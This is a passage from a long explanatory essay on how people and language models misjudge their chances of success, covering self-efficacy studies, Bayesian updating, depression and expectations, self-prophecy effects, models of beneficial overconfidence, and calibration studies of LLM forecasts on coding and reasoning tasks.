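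Programmes that gave feedback raised confidence most, with effect sizes (d) of 0.43 for feedback on past performance and 0.44 for comparisons with other people. Persuasion was associated with lower confidence, but 33 of the 37 groups received it in some form, which left only four groups for comparison.

The result for graded tasks is surprising because Bandura's theory implies that they should help. It may not be due to chance, since a separate meta-analysis, *What are the most effective techniques in changing obese individuals' physical activity*, found the same pattern. However, nobody randomly assigned the techniques to programmes, and trainers may use small steps mainly with people who are struggling. Ashford and colleagues also used confidence scores from the end of each programme, when people on a graded plan might have only just reached its hardest tasks.

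Treatments that raise people's self-efficacy can also change their behaviour. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (Sheeran et al., 2016) combined experiments in which a treatment raised self-efficacy above that of a control group. Those treatments also strengthened intentions (d = 0.51) and changed health behaviour (d = 0.47). An effect of 0.47 means that the average treated person scored higher on health behaviour than about 68% of the control group.

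In Ashford and colleagues' data, by contrast, groups whose confidence rose more did not reliably become more active (the correlation was 0.27 across 24 groups). One likely reason is that Sheeran and colleagues left out treatments that had failed to raise self-efficacy. Their 0.47 estimates the effect of treatments that do raise confidence, and a typical programme may achieve much less.

When confidence and behaviour both improve, the confidence may not have caused the change in behaviour. Supervised running three times a week, for example, can improve both confidence and fitness. People can also do more without becoming much more confident. The programmes for obese adults increased physical activity by d = 0.50 but self-efficacy by only d = 0.23.

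### Raising a belief or correcting it

Most self-efficacy studies never measure p, so they cannot show that participants were underconfident to begin with. Suppose a programme raises everybody's q by 20 points and their p by 5:

| Person | q before | q after | p before | p after | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underconfident | 30% | 50% | 60% | 65% | −30 | −15 |
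| Accurate | 60% | 80% | 60% | 65% | 0 | +15 |
| Overconfident | 75% | 95% | 60% | 65% | +15 | +30 |

The average size of the three people's errors has grown from 15 points to 20, and only the underconfident person has become more accurate. Researchers who measured only q would still count the programme as a success with all three.

The programme may still be worthwhile, since everybody's chance of success rose. To find out whether it corrected anyone's beliefs, researchers would have to ask participants to estimate their probability of success and compare those estimates with the results. They would also need results from people who expect to fail, which means persuading or paying some of them to try.

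### Testing a low forecast

Cognitive therapists do something similar with one patient at a time. In a behavioural experiment, the patient tests a belief that has been holding them back. For the runner, it might go like this:

1. Before the session, write down a forecast that anyone could check, such as "I will stop before the half hour is up", and how likely it seems.
2. Write down how hard the session is for a beginner and what finishing it would mean.
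3. Go, and avoid help that could get the credit afterwards, such as a friend who persuades the group to slow down.
4. That evening, write the result next to the forecast and compare them.
5. Make a new forecast for the next session.

How much should one success change the forecast? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the runner sees two possibilities. If they are fit enough, they will finish 80% of sessions, and if they are not, they will finish 20%. They think there is a 20% chance that they are fit enough, so they put their chance of finishing at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. In fact they are fit enough, so p is 80%. Bayes' rule gives these results:

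| What happens | Believed chance of being fit enough | New forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20% | 32% |
| They finish one session | 50% | 50% |
| They finish two sessions | 80% | 68% |
| They finish one, but decide it was easy enough for 80% of unfit people | 20% | 32% |
| They fail to finish the first session | 6% | 24% |

The runner should judge the session's difficulty beforehand, because they will learn nothing from succeeding if they decide afterwards that it was easy. *You Were Better Than Expected*, a study of how expectations change, likewise recommends that therapists design behavioural experiments so that patients don't dismiss the result.

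If a session is so easy that every fit person and 95% of unfit people can finish it, finishing it should raise the runner's forecast for an ordinary session by only half a point. Graded tasks are therefore a compromise, because the first steps have to be easy enough for the person to attempt, but the person learns most from completing steps that someone less capable would probably fail.

Even a fit runner fails one session in five, and a failure on the first attempt would make this runner's forecast worse. Agreeing on several attempts in advance is therefore better. Someone who is fit enough will finish at least two sessions out of three about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who isn't.

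### Explaining away good results

People with depression may be especially likely to dismiss a success. *On the Maintenance of Expectations in Major Depression* describes two ways to do this, which psychologists call cognitive immunization. They can treat the success as an exception ("it was an easy task") or doubt the information itself, for example by deciding that someone who praised them was only being kind.

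Kube, Rief and colleagues (2019), in *Why dysfunctional expectations in depression persist*, gave the same performance test to 58 people with major depression and 59 healthy people. The healthy people changed their expectations when feedback contradicted them, but the depressed people did not. In a second experiment, with 59 people who had raised levels of depression, varying how participants appraised the feedback affected how much their expectations changed.

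The second result has not held up well. Houben, Rief and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating the Value of Positive Feedback Does Not Influence Expectation Change*, repeated the experiment with 139 depressed hospital patients. They warned the patients that the test would be very difficult, asked them to judge what other people had felt in 12 situations, and told them all that they were in the top 15%. Some then read that the test was reliable and predicted success in life, and others read that it was unreliable and predicted nothing.

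Patients' expectations changed by similar amounts whichever text they read. The texts also did not change how much patients dismissed the feedback, so the experiment could not test whether dismissing it affects how much expectations change. Patients who dismissed it more did revise their expectations slightly less (a correlation of −0.15). *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* studied three groups of people recruited outside clinics and found no evidence that this kind of dismissal plays a role in how people update their beliefs.

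The hospital patients' feedback was also invented, so any doubts patients had about it were justified, and the researchers did not examine how well patients had really done. Experiments like this can show that depressed people respond less to good news, but not that their expectations were too low. In Katyal and colleagues' experiments (see section five), people with more symptoms learned normally from true feedback, though that feedback was about many separate answers rather than one surprisingly good overall result.

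People may accept good news more easily when it is only moderately good. *How the Discrepancy Between Prior Expectations and New Information Influences Expectation Updating* reports two studies, with 379 and 292 participants, in which people found moderately positive information the most credible. Their expectations also changed most after moderate surprises, but this effect was small in one study and not statistically significant in the other. The studies therefore give at most weak support for letting people build up to a big success gradually.

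Patients can also discount other people's successes. In *Differences between persistent and episodic depression in processing novel positive information*, Kube, Rapo and colleagues (2025) showed 156 patients videos of actors playing people whom psychotherapy had helped. The 54 patients with persistent depression, which lasts at least two years, raised their expectations of therapy less than those with episodic depression did. The gap was especially large when the researchers asked patients to note how they differed from the people in the videos.

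People with persistent depression have more often had treatments fail, so some of their caution may be justified. Their expectations were also partly about whether therapy works, which is different from whether they can do what it requires. Still, the result suggests choosing role models whom the person sees as similar to themselves.

*What to target* describes a planned trial that will more directly test working on expectations in treatment. The trial will assign 150 people with major depression to therapy focused on their expectations, therapy focused on their response to rewards, or a waiting list.

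### Telling students where they stand

If people are underconfident because they lack information, the simplest remedy is to give it to them, but this does not always improve their performance. Azmat, Bagues and colleagues (2019), in *What You Don't Know…Can't Hurt You*, found that university students who could see how they ranked did worse in their exams for a time.

According to the 2016 version of the paper, researchers randomly chose lecture groups at a university in Madrid. Every six months, starting in their second year, 623 students in these groups received a link showing which tenth of their year they were in. Another 354 students saw only their own grades. In a separate survey of 57 students from the following year, the average student placed themselves 18 percentiles too low. Grades fall sharply in the first year of university, and students may not have realised that everyone's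 grades had fallen.

In the regular exams of their second year, students who had access to their rank passed about 0.36 fewer exams than the others, who passed about eight. The researchers had not asked the students in the experiment what they believed, so they used the survey to predict who would be underestimating themselves:

| Predicted belief about own rank | Students | Effect on exams passed |
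| --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | 644 | −0.47 |
| About right | 142 | Close to zero |
| Too high | 180 | +0.26 (not statistically significant) |

The students made up half the lost ground in that summer's retakes, and by the end of the degree the two groups did not differ in grades, exams passed or drop-out rates. Students with access to their rank were more satisfied with their courses, and those surveyed at the end of the degree knew their rank more accurately.

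The researchers think that students who wanted to beat their classmates relaxed when they learned they were already ahead. Students did not report studying less, but they reported their study time in broad bands, which could hide a small drop. The researchers cite a laboratory experiment by Kuhnen and Tymula in which people who ranked higher than they expected also reduced their effort, while those who ranked lower increased it, and performance rose overall.

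However, students can misjudge their rank without misjudging their own chance of passing. Like the runners in section three, many of these students may have been wrong mainly about other people. Correcting a low belief should help most when the belief keeps someone from trying, but this experiment could not test that because all the students had already enrolled and were taking their exams.

### Penalties and warnings for people who expect to fail

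A fine for failing can discourage someone who expects to fail. Suppose success is worth 10, trying costs 1, and a person has a 60% chance of success but believes it is 20%. Trying seems to be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so they try. With a fine of 3 for failing, trying seems to be worth −1.4. They will decline the fine if it is optional and will not try if it is compulsory, even though, at their true chance of success, trying would still be worth 3.8 with the fine.

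Without a fine, someone who believes their chance of success is 5% would stay away, because they expect trying to be worth −0.5. A payment of 1 for turning up, whatever the result, would get them to start. A fine of 1 for staying away would too, but they wouldn't agree to it, because they would expect to lose whether they turned up or not.

Acland and Levy's $100 for going to the gym, which most people earned, was a payment of this kind. A similar offer might get doubtful people to try often enough to learn from their attempts. A fine for staying away would be less useful, because it would punish failure if a person doubts they will turn up at all.

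People who expect less of themselves may avoid such contracts. The gym members in section seven accepted fewer of them after lowering their forecasts, but they still overestimated themselves, so this is only indirect evidence of how underconfident people would behave.

Underconfident people could be drawn to commitments that take away their choice because they wrongly think they need them, like the people in section five who keep an insistent trainer.

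Warnings about how hard something is may also discourage people who already doubt themselves. In Ashford and colleagues' review of exercise programmes, those that had people list obstacles raised confidence less than the others, and those that had people work out how to overcome obstacles did no better. The researchers suggest that listing obstacles makes people rehearse the reasons exercise would be difficult.

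Warning underconfident people that capable people also have early setbacks could protect them. In the earlier example, failing the first session lowered the runner's estimate of their chance of being fit enough from 20% to 6%. If they had known that fit beginners finish only half of their first sessions, the same failure would have lowered it to 14%.

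## What if the prediction changes the behaviour?

A person's forecast can change their chance of success. Someone who expects to finish a race may train harder as a result, or may feel safe and train less. Let p(q) be a person's true chance of success when they believe their chance is q. Their belief is calibrated if the two are equal, so that p(q) = q.

Suppose that people who put their chance of success below 50% give up at the first difficulty and succeed 20% of the time, while those who put it at 50% or higher persist and succeed 70% of the time. Forecasts of 20% and 70% are then both calibrated. Someone who forecasts 40% is overconfident by 20 points, and a recalibration rule fitted to their record would lower their forecast to 20%. That forecast would be accurate, but they would still succeed only 20% of the time. If a coach convinced them that their chance was 70%, that forecast would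 also be accurate, and they would succeed more than three times as often.

Calibration doesn't distinguish between these two corrections, and the worse one gets the better Brier score. A calibrated forecast of probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 20% and 0.21 at 70%, and lower scores are better. The choice between the corrections should therefore depend on what the person wants to happen, as well as on how accurate they will be.

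Now suppose that confidence makes people work less hard, so that someone who forecasts a chance of success q has a true chance p = 0.9 − 0.6q. Setting p equal to q gives 1.6q = 0.9, so the only calibrated forecast is about 56%. Someone who forecasts 90% has a true chance of 36%. If they learn this and lower their forecast to 36%, they will work harder and their chance will rise to 68%, which makes them underconfident. If they keep adopting their latest success rate as their forecast, they will overshoot by less each time and end up near 56%.

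More generally, suppose each extra point of confidence changes the true chance by s points, where s is less than 1. To become calibrated, the person has to move their forecast by the current gap between q and p, divided by 1 − s. In the slack example, s is −0.6 and the gap is 54 points, so the forecast should fall by 34 points. If confidence helps and s is 0.5, an overconfident person with a gap of 20 points has to lower their forecast by 40 points, because their true chance falls along with it.

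Two different beliefs can both be calibrated only if confidence affects the outcome very strongly. For forecasts of 20% and 70% to both be calibrated, moving from the lower forecast to the higher must raise the true chance of success by 50 points. There may also be no calibrated belief. If everyone who forecast a chance below 50% succeeded 70% of the time, and everyone else succeeded 20% of the time, every forecast would be wrong.

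### Predicting a good deed

In 1980, Steven Sherman reported three experiments in which asking people to predict what they would do changed what they did. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results:

| Request | Agreed, with no earlier prediction | Predicted they would agree | Agreed, after predicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect money for a cancer charity for three hours | 4% | 48% | 31% |
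| Write an essay against their own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the national anthem over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |

When people predicted whether they would do charity work, their predictions were too high by 44 percentage points compared with the behaviour of people who had made no prediction, but by only 17 points compared with what they then did themselves. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the prediction moves behaviour towards it.

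Small experiments on other behaviour seemed to confirm the effect. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned students the evening before a US presidential election. All of those asked for a prediction said they would vote. Among the students whose votes the researchers could check, 87% of those asked voted, compared with 62% of those not asked. Another experiment involved 95 health club members who had not visited for at least a month. Those who had predicted whether they would go averaged about ten visits over the next six months, and the rest averaged five.

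Larger tests were less encouraging. Among 1,139 Seattle voters, turnout was 86% for those who predicted whether they would vote and 87% for those who didn't. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports no significant difference in an experiment with 1,160 registered voters before a 2000 primary. Asking for a prediction also didn't raise turnout among people who vote some of the time, the only group on which some researchers had suggested it works.

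Meta-analyses also found smaller effects as the evidence improved. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) found an average effect of d = 0.24 across 116 tests. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) included questions about past behaviour and found an average of 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an average of 0.06 across 43 health studies. The six preregistered studies among them averaged −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

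Most of the questionnaires in those six studies asked about attitudes and intentions, so the studies are not a fair test of Sherman's claim. According to Wilding and colleagues, the effect in the earlier meta-analysis was 0.29 for self-predictions and 0.12 for intentions. Sherman's effect may therefore be real for some predictions, but a change from 4% to 31% is almost certainly not typical.

These experiments compare people who made a forecast with people who made none, so they don't measure how p changes with q. *Finishing on time* (Buehler, Peetz and Griffin, 2010) came closer, with four experiments that gave people different starting points for estimating when they would finish a task. This moved their predictions earlier or later. The predictions affected when people finished tasks they could do in one sitting, but not tasks that needed several sessions. The researchers think a prediction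 helps people get started and that its influence then fades. This suggests that an optimistic forecast might partly fulfil itself for a short task such as a tax form, but not for a long one such as a dissertation.

Even in a single sitting, confidence doesn't always affect performance, as Van Marcke and colleagues' visual tasks showed in section six.

### When confidence breeds slack

Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, used a computer game to study how confidence affects effort. Beck and Schmidt (2018) describe the game in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*. Players had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could, one at a time. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They skipped small squares more often than large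 ones, but spent more time on the small squares they attempted.

Effort was therefore lowest when people had too little confidence to try, jumped once they thought a square was worth attempting, and then fell as they became more confident. If success depended only on effort, the most useful belief would be just high enough to make the person try. But the large squares really were easier, so it made sense to spend less time on them. Reducing effort does harm when someone gives a hard task only as much time as an easy one needs.

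Feeling confident about an exam may lower a student's motivation and performance. In *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, Vancouver and Kendall (2006) questioned 63 students before each of five exams. When students were more confident than usual, they tended to be less motivated and to do worse.

Researchers disagree about how general this is. Bandura argued in 2012 that the negative results came from faulty methods. In a reply on Ohio University's website, Vancouver's group calls 15 of Bandura's 20 criticisms false or mostly false and the other five trivial.

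*A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) combined studies that followed the same people over time. A person's confidence correlated at 0.23 with how well they did next. However, people who practise a task tend to become both better and more confident, which produces a correlation even if confidence has no effect. Once the researchers allowed for this trend, the correlation fell to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The correlation between past performance and later confidence was 0.30 after the same adjustment.

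On average, confidence seems to reflect past success much more than it causes future success or failure. Across types of task and study, the correlation between confidence and later performance ranged from −0.02 to 0.33. That gives little support to a general rule as steep as p = 0.9 − 0.6q, though some people may ease off and others try harder without this showing in an average.

Easing off on one task can also free time for others. Beck and Schmidt found that people taking a maths test spent less time on questions they felt confident about, most clearly when time was short. Under that pressure, those who spent a moderate amount of time per question got the best overall results. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which greater confidence lowered the quality of people's work but increased the number of tasks they took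 on. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the person needs one excellent result or many adequate ones.

### Trusting one's own restraint

Confidence can also lower the chance of success by changing the situations people put themselves in. Suppose two people have stopped smoking. The more confident one has better self-control and resists 95% of the time when out with smokers, but goes out with them ten times in a month. The other resists only 90% of the time but goes out with them twice. If the evenings are independent, the confident person has a 60% chance of getting through the month without smoking (0.95¹⁰), and the other has an 81% chance (0.9²).

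Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) call the tendency to overestimate one's control over impulses "restraint bias". They followed 55 people from a stop-smoking programme who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. According to the British Psychological Society, those who claimed more control over their impulses made less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers. Four months later, those with an inflated view of their control were more likely to have relapsed.

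The smokers' results are weak evidence that confidence caused the relapses, because the study had only 55 people and did not randomly assign them to greater or lesser confidence. But the mechanism is plausible, which suggests that someone who has just become more confident about resisting cigarettes should keep avoiding smokers' parties for a while, since the avoidance may be part of why they have resisted so far.

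### Can overconfidence pay?

Economists have described several ways a forecast that is too high could leave people better off. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, start from present bias. Suppose a task costs an immediate effort of 4 and brings a later benefit of 10 if it succeeds. When planning ahead, a person wants to try if their chance of success is above 40%. On the day, they give the benefit only half its weight, so they try only if they believe their chance is above 80%. If their true chance is 60%, they will try only if they overestimate it as more than 80%, and trying is what they wanted to do when planning.

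One way to stay overconfident is to forget bad news. Say the person is equally likely to get good news, which means their chance is 90%, or bad news, which means it is 60%:

| The person | After good news | After bad news | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembers both | Tries, worth 5 | Doesn't try | 2.5 |
| Forgets bad news and doesn't know it | Tries, worth 5 | Tries, worth 2 | 3.5 |
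| Forgets bad news and knows it | Doesn't try | Doesn't try | 0 |

People who know that they always forget bad news learn nothing from not remembering any. They put their chance of success at 75%, which is too low to make them try even when the news was good. Forgetting can also backfire on people who don't know they do it. If bad news meant a 30% chance of success, they would still try and lose 1 on average each time.

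Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, assume instead that confidence directly improves performance. In a simple example of this kind, success is worth 10, the effort varies evenly between 0 and 10, and p = 0.4 + 0.2q. The person tries whenever the effort is less than 10q:

| Belief | True chance | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (calibrated) | 50% | 1.25 |
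| 67% | 53% | 1.33 |
| 83% | 57% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.00 |

A little overconfidence helps because it raises the chance of success on every attempt, while the extra attempts it leads to are only slightly wasteful. But the gain is small, and someone who puts their chance of success above 83% does worse than someone with a calibrated belief.

In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, by Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, optimism is beneficial because it is pleasant. For example, a job takes ten hours over two evenings, and the unpleasantness of each evening is the square of the hours worked. An accurate planner works five hours each evening, for a total of 50. An optimist who thinks the job takes eight hours works four on the first evening and has to work six on the second, for a total of 52. Beforehand, though, the optimist expected only 32, so the wait was much more pleasant even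 though the planning was slightly worse. If optimists commit to working five hours on the first evening, they can keep their optimism and avoid the extra unpleasantness.

This model fits experiments in which bonuses for finishing quickly made people's predictions more optimistic and bonuses for accurate predictions made them less optimistic. Brunnermeier and colleagues also cite Ariely and Wertenbroch's deadline study, which did not replicate (see section seven). In the model, an optimist gains only from looking forward to an easy job, but someone who has promised the work to a colleague may care more about the second evening.

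A person can't easily use any of these models to choose how overconfident to be, because they would first have to know their true chance of following through and then stop believing it. A helper could give them an exaggerated estimate instead, but this would mean deceiving them, and the helper would lose their trust if the person found out.

### Believing it because one has resolved to

Suppose someone resolves to quit smoking, knowing that most people who try relapse. Philosophers disagree about whether that person may believe they will succeed.

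William James, whose climber appeared in section one, argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people are sometimes entitled to believe without sufficient evidence, and that faith in a fact can help bring it about. How far the climber has to go beyond his evidence depends on how confident he must be to jump well. If confidence raises his chance of clearing the crevasse from 20% to 70%, a belief of 70% will be accurate as soon as he holds it. If he can jump well only when he feels certain, he has to believe his chance is 100% when it is 70%, and his evidence will still contradict that belief after he adopts it.

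J. David Velleman defended accurate self-fulfilling beliefs in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989). He argued that intending to do something partly involves believing that one will do it, and that this belief helps to make itself true. Someone deciding between tea and coffee may have no evidence about which they will drink. They are free to believe either, because they will have good reason to expect whichever one they settle on. Rae Langton objects in *Intention as Faith* (2004) that they still form the belief before they have the evidence for it. Velleman's argument also doesn't extend to cases where success is unlikely. If only 30% of smokers who are sure they will quit actually do, a smoker who is sure still lacks good reason to expect to quit.

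In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers promises and resolutions to do something difficult, such as staying married for life. People seem insincere if they promise this without believing they will do it, and irrational if they believe it despite the statistics. Marušić answers that when an action is up to us, we can settle whether we will do it by deciding, based on our reasons for doing it, and that someone who only predicts their behaviour from the statistics treats their own choice as if it were somebody else's.

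Evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should follow the evidence, can reply that a decision is itself evidence of what someone will do, and often weak evidence. In Poon and colleagues' telephone survey, fewer than a third of people did what they had intended. A friend who knew everything the smoker knew might reasonably give the smoker a 30% chance of succeeding, and it is hard to see why the smoker's own estimate should differ. The smoker can also be sincere without expecting to succeed, like the batter in section one who expected to strike out. Marušić could answer that most couples want a promise to stay together, which is different from a promise to try.

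The evidentialist has the better case when q is a probability that guides other decisions. Marušić's argument concerns whether one may believe that one will act, and it doesn't give a probability. He still treats the difficulty as a reason to think carefully about whether to make the promise and how to keep it. A smoker who believes they will quit and one who gives themselves a 30% chance can both throw away their cigarettes and avoid smokers' parties. But however firmly they have resolved to quit, both need to know the odds before accepting a contract that costs them $80 if they relapse.

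## Do language models misjudge their own success in the same way?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually overestimate their chance of completing a task, as people do. They can also underestimate it, for instance on easy questions or after criticism. Some lower their estimates after failing, but others hardly change them.

Researchers can test a model's judgement of its own success in ways that are rarely possible with people. They can run the model on a task it has declined and see whether it succeeds. They can also estimate p for a single task by giving the model that task dozens of times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

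### Forecasts before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that failing would be a very costly mistake. Most models gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

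Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer, for example to configure a system or repair software. Each model made up to 32 attempts at each task:

| Model | Solved, easier tasks | Forecast minus solved | Solved, harder tasks | Forecast minus solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | +13 points | 62% | +15 points |
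| Tmax-9B | 55% | +22 points | 32% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | +38 points | 22% | +41 points |

On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks by almost as much as their success rates fell. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate dropped by 20 points and its average forecast by about 17. Difficulty therefore explains little of the overconfidence here, which depended much more on which model made the forecast.

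In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the newest model in these studies, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. For the other 87, the model's average forecast of success was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.35. Forecasting 10% for every conjecture would have scored 0.09.

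However, the forecasts did help distinguish the conjectures the model solved from those it didn't. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model will solve.

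Part of the gap probably arises because the model chose only conjectures it rated above 50%. If its forecasts contain random errors, many of those above 50% will be too high. The selection also hides any underconfidence, because nobody tested the conjectures the model rated lower.

### Sensible choices from wrong forecasts

To see how such errors affect decisions, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It could see all its earlier contracts and results.

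The researchers combined two kinds of task, those every model had solved and those every model had failed, in all 512 possible sequences, so each contract had a 50% chance of success. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its forecast was above a certain threshold and declined the rest. They made poor decisions mainly because their forecasts were too high, which is how the decision model in section four explains overconfident choices. But each model gave its forecast and decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent.

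Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide more direct evidence by changing a model's confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer, and compared its internal activity when its confidence was high and when it was low. The model declined less often when they added the difference between the two to its activity on other questions, and more often when they subtracted it. The intervention may also have directly affected the choice to decline, because they defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to declining. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen also tended to decline when their confidence was low, but the researchers did not intervene in these models.

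### Learning from failed contracts

Some models made better decisions over successive contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also improved considerably. All the models were told to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, but GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero.

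No model's average forecast fell to the correct 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell only a little, but it accepted far fewer contracts because it avoided risk. For example, a model that accepts only contracts with a forecast above 75% will accept a contract at 80% but decline it if the forecast falls to 70%. If the true chance is 50%, both forecasts are too high, but the model's caution partly makes up for the error. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling which contracts it could fulfil.

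Eight results are limited evidence, so a model can learn from them correctly and still change its forecasts only slightly. If its initial forecast of 80% had the weight of 50 earlier attempts, like that of the surer swimmer in section five, four successes in eight contracts should lower it only to 76%. The mistake would then be giving the initial forecast too much weight.

### Forecasts during and after the work

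Barkan and colleagues also had ten OpenAI and Claude models repair faults in existing software, using up to 70 commands per task and forecasting their success again after each command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly raised their forecasts on tasks they went on to complete, but later also raised them on tasks they failed to complete. Models that reason step by step before answering were no better at forecasting than the rest.

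Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 harder repair tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at various stages. After the work, it did so once in an ordinary review and once after instructions to look for bugs:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
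| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Seeing the finished repair did not help the copies tell good work from bad. They were slightly worse at this after the ordinary review than before the work began, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from how difficult the task is.

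The models' forecasts of success fell during the work about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed, so the fall is weak evidence that they were responding to trouble. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell slightly more on the tasks it solved, and three quarters of the way through it was underconfident by 10 points.

These results seem to conflict with the rising forecasts of the Claude Sonnet models. The instructions may explain the difference, because the copies that judged unfinished work had to consider whether the approach was sound and whether the work showed signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed.

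### When models underestimate themselves

Language models show the hard-easy effect too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It measured their confidence in answers they had just given, not forecasts about future tasks. On average, the models were 88% sure of their answers and right 79% of the time. But on science questions and reading passages, which were easy for them, all except the smallest model tended to be underconfident.

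The researchers also designed a test that varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. A model guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. It then stated the chance that its guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers calculated the true chance from official US life tables. The models gave themselves a 34% chance of being right to within one year, when the true chance was 10%, and an 80% chance of being right to within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

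Lucky or unlucky outcomes can't explain this pattern, because the researchers used calculated chances. Random error in the stated confidence still could, as in the 200-person example in section two, and Michael and colleagues favour that explanation. The five reasoning models did much better than the others, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average true chance of 54.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident by about 4 percentage points.

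Criticism can also make a model underconfident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Having already chosen an answer raised the models' confidence in it and made them less likely to change it. But they gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it, and more than Bayes' rule would justify. A user who objects to an overconfident answer may therefore lower the model's confidence too far.

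### Which human causes need not apply?

Present bias is not needed to explain the models' overconfidence, because a model that accepted a programming contract wrote the program straight away, unlike a gym member planning next week's visits. Forgetting doesn't explain the model's errors either, because its earlier results were still in its context.

Overconfidence can therefore arise and persist without present bias or forgetting. Both may still be just as important in people, since the same error can have several causes.

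Like people, language models tend to give round numbers, perhaps because they learn from human writing. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, 91% of the confidence figures from the models without step-by-step reasoning were multiples of 5%. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training may teach models to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

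### Correcting the forecasts

Looking for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods Kaddour and colleagues compared, though all three models remained overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the forecasts by about 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so it added no useful information about which repairs worked. Recalibrating the ordinary forecasts with a formula like the one in section six worked much better, with an average calibration error of 1 point compared with 30.

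The other two models' forecasts fell more on failed repairs than on successful ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and by 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the search found some real faults, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Like the premortem in section six, the search only lowers forecasts, so it would be a poor remedy for one that is already too low, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 17%.

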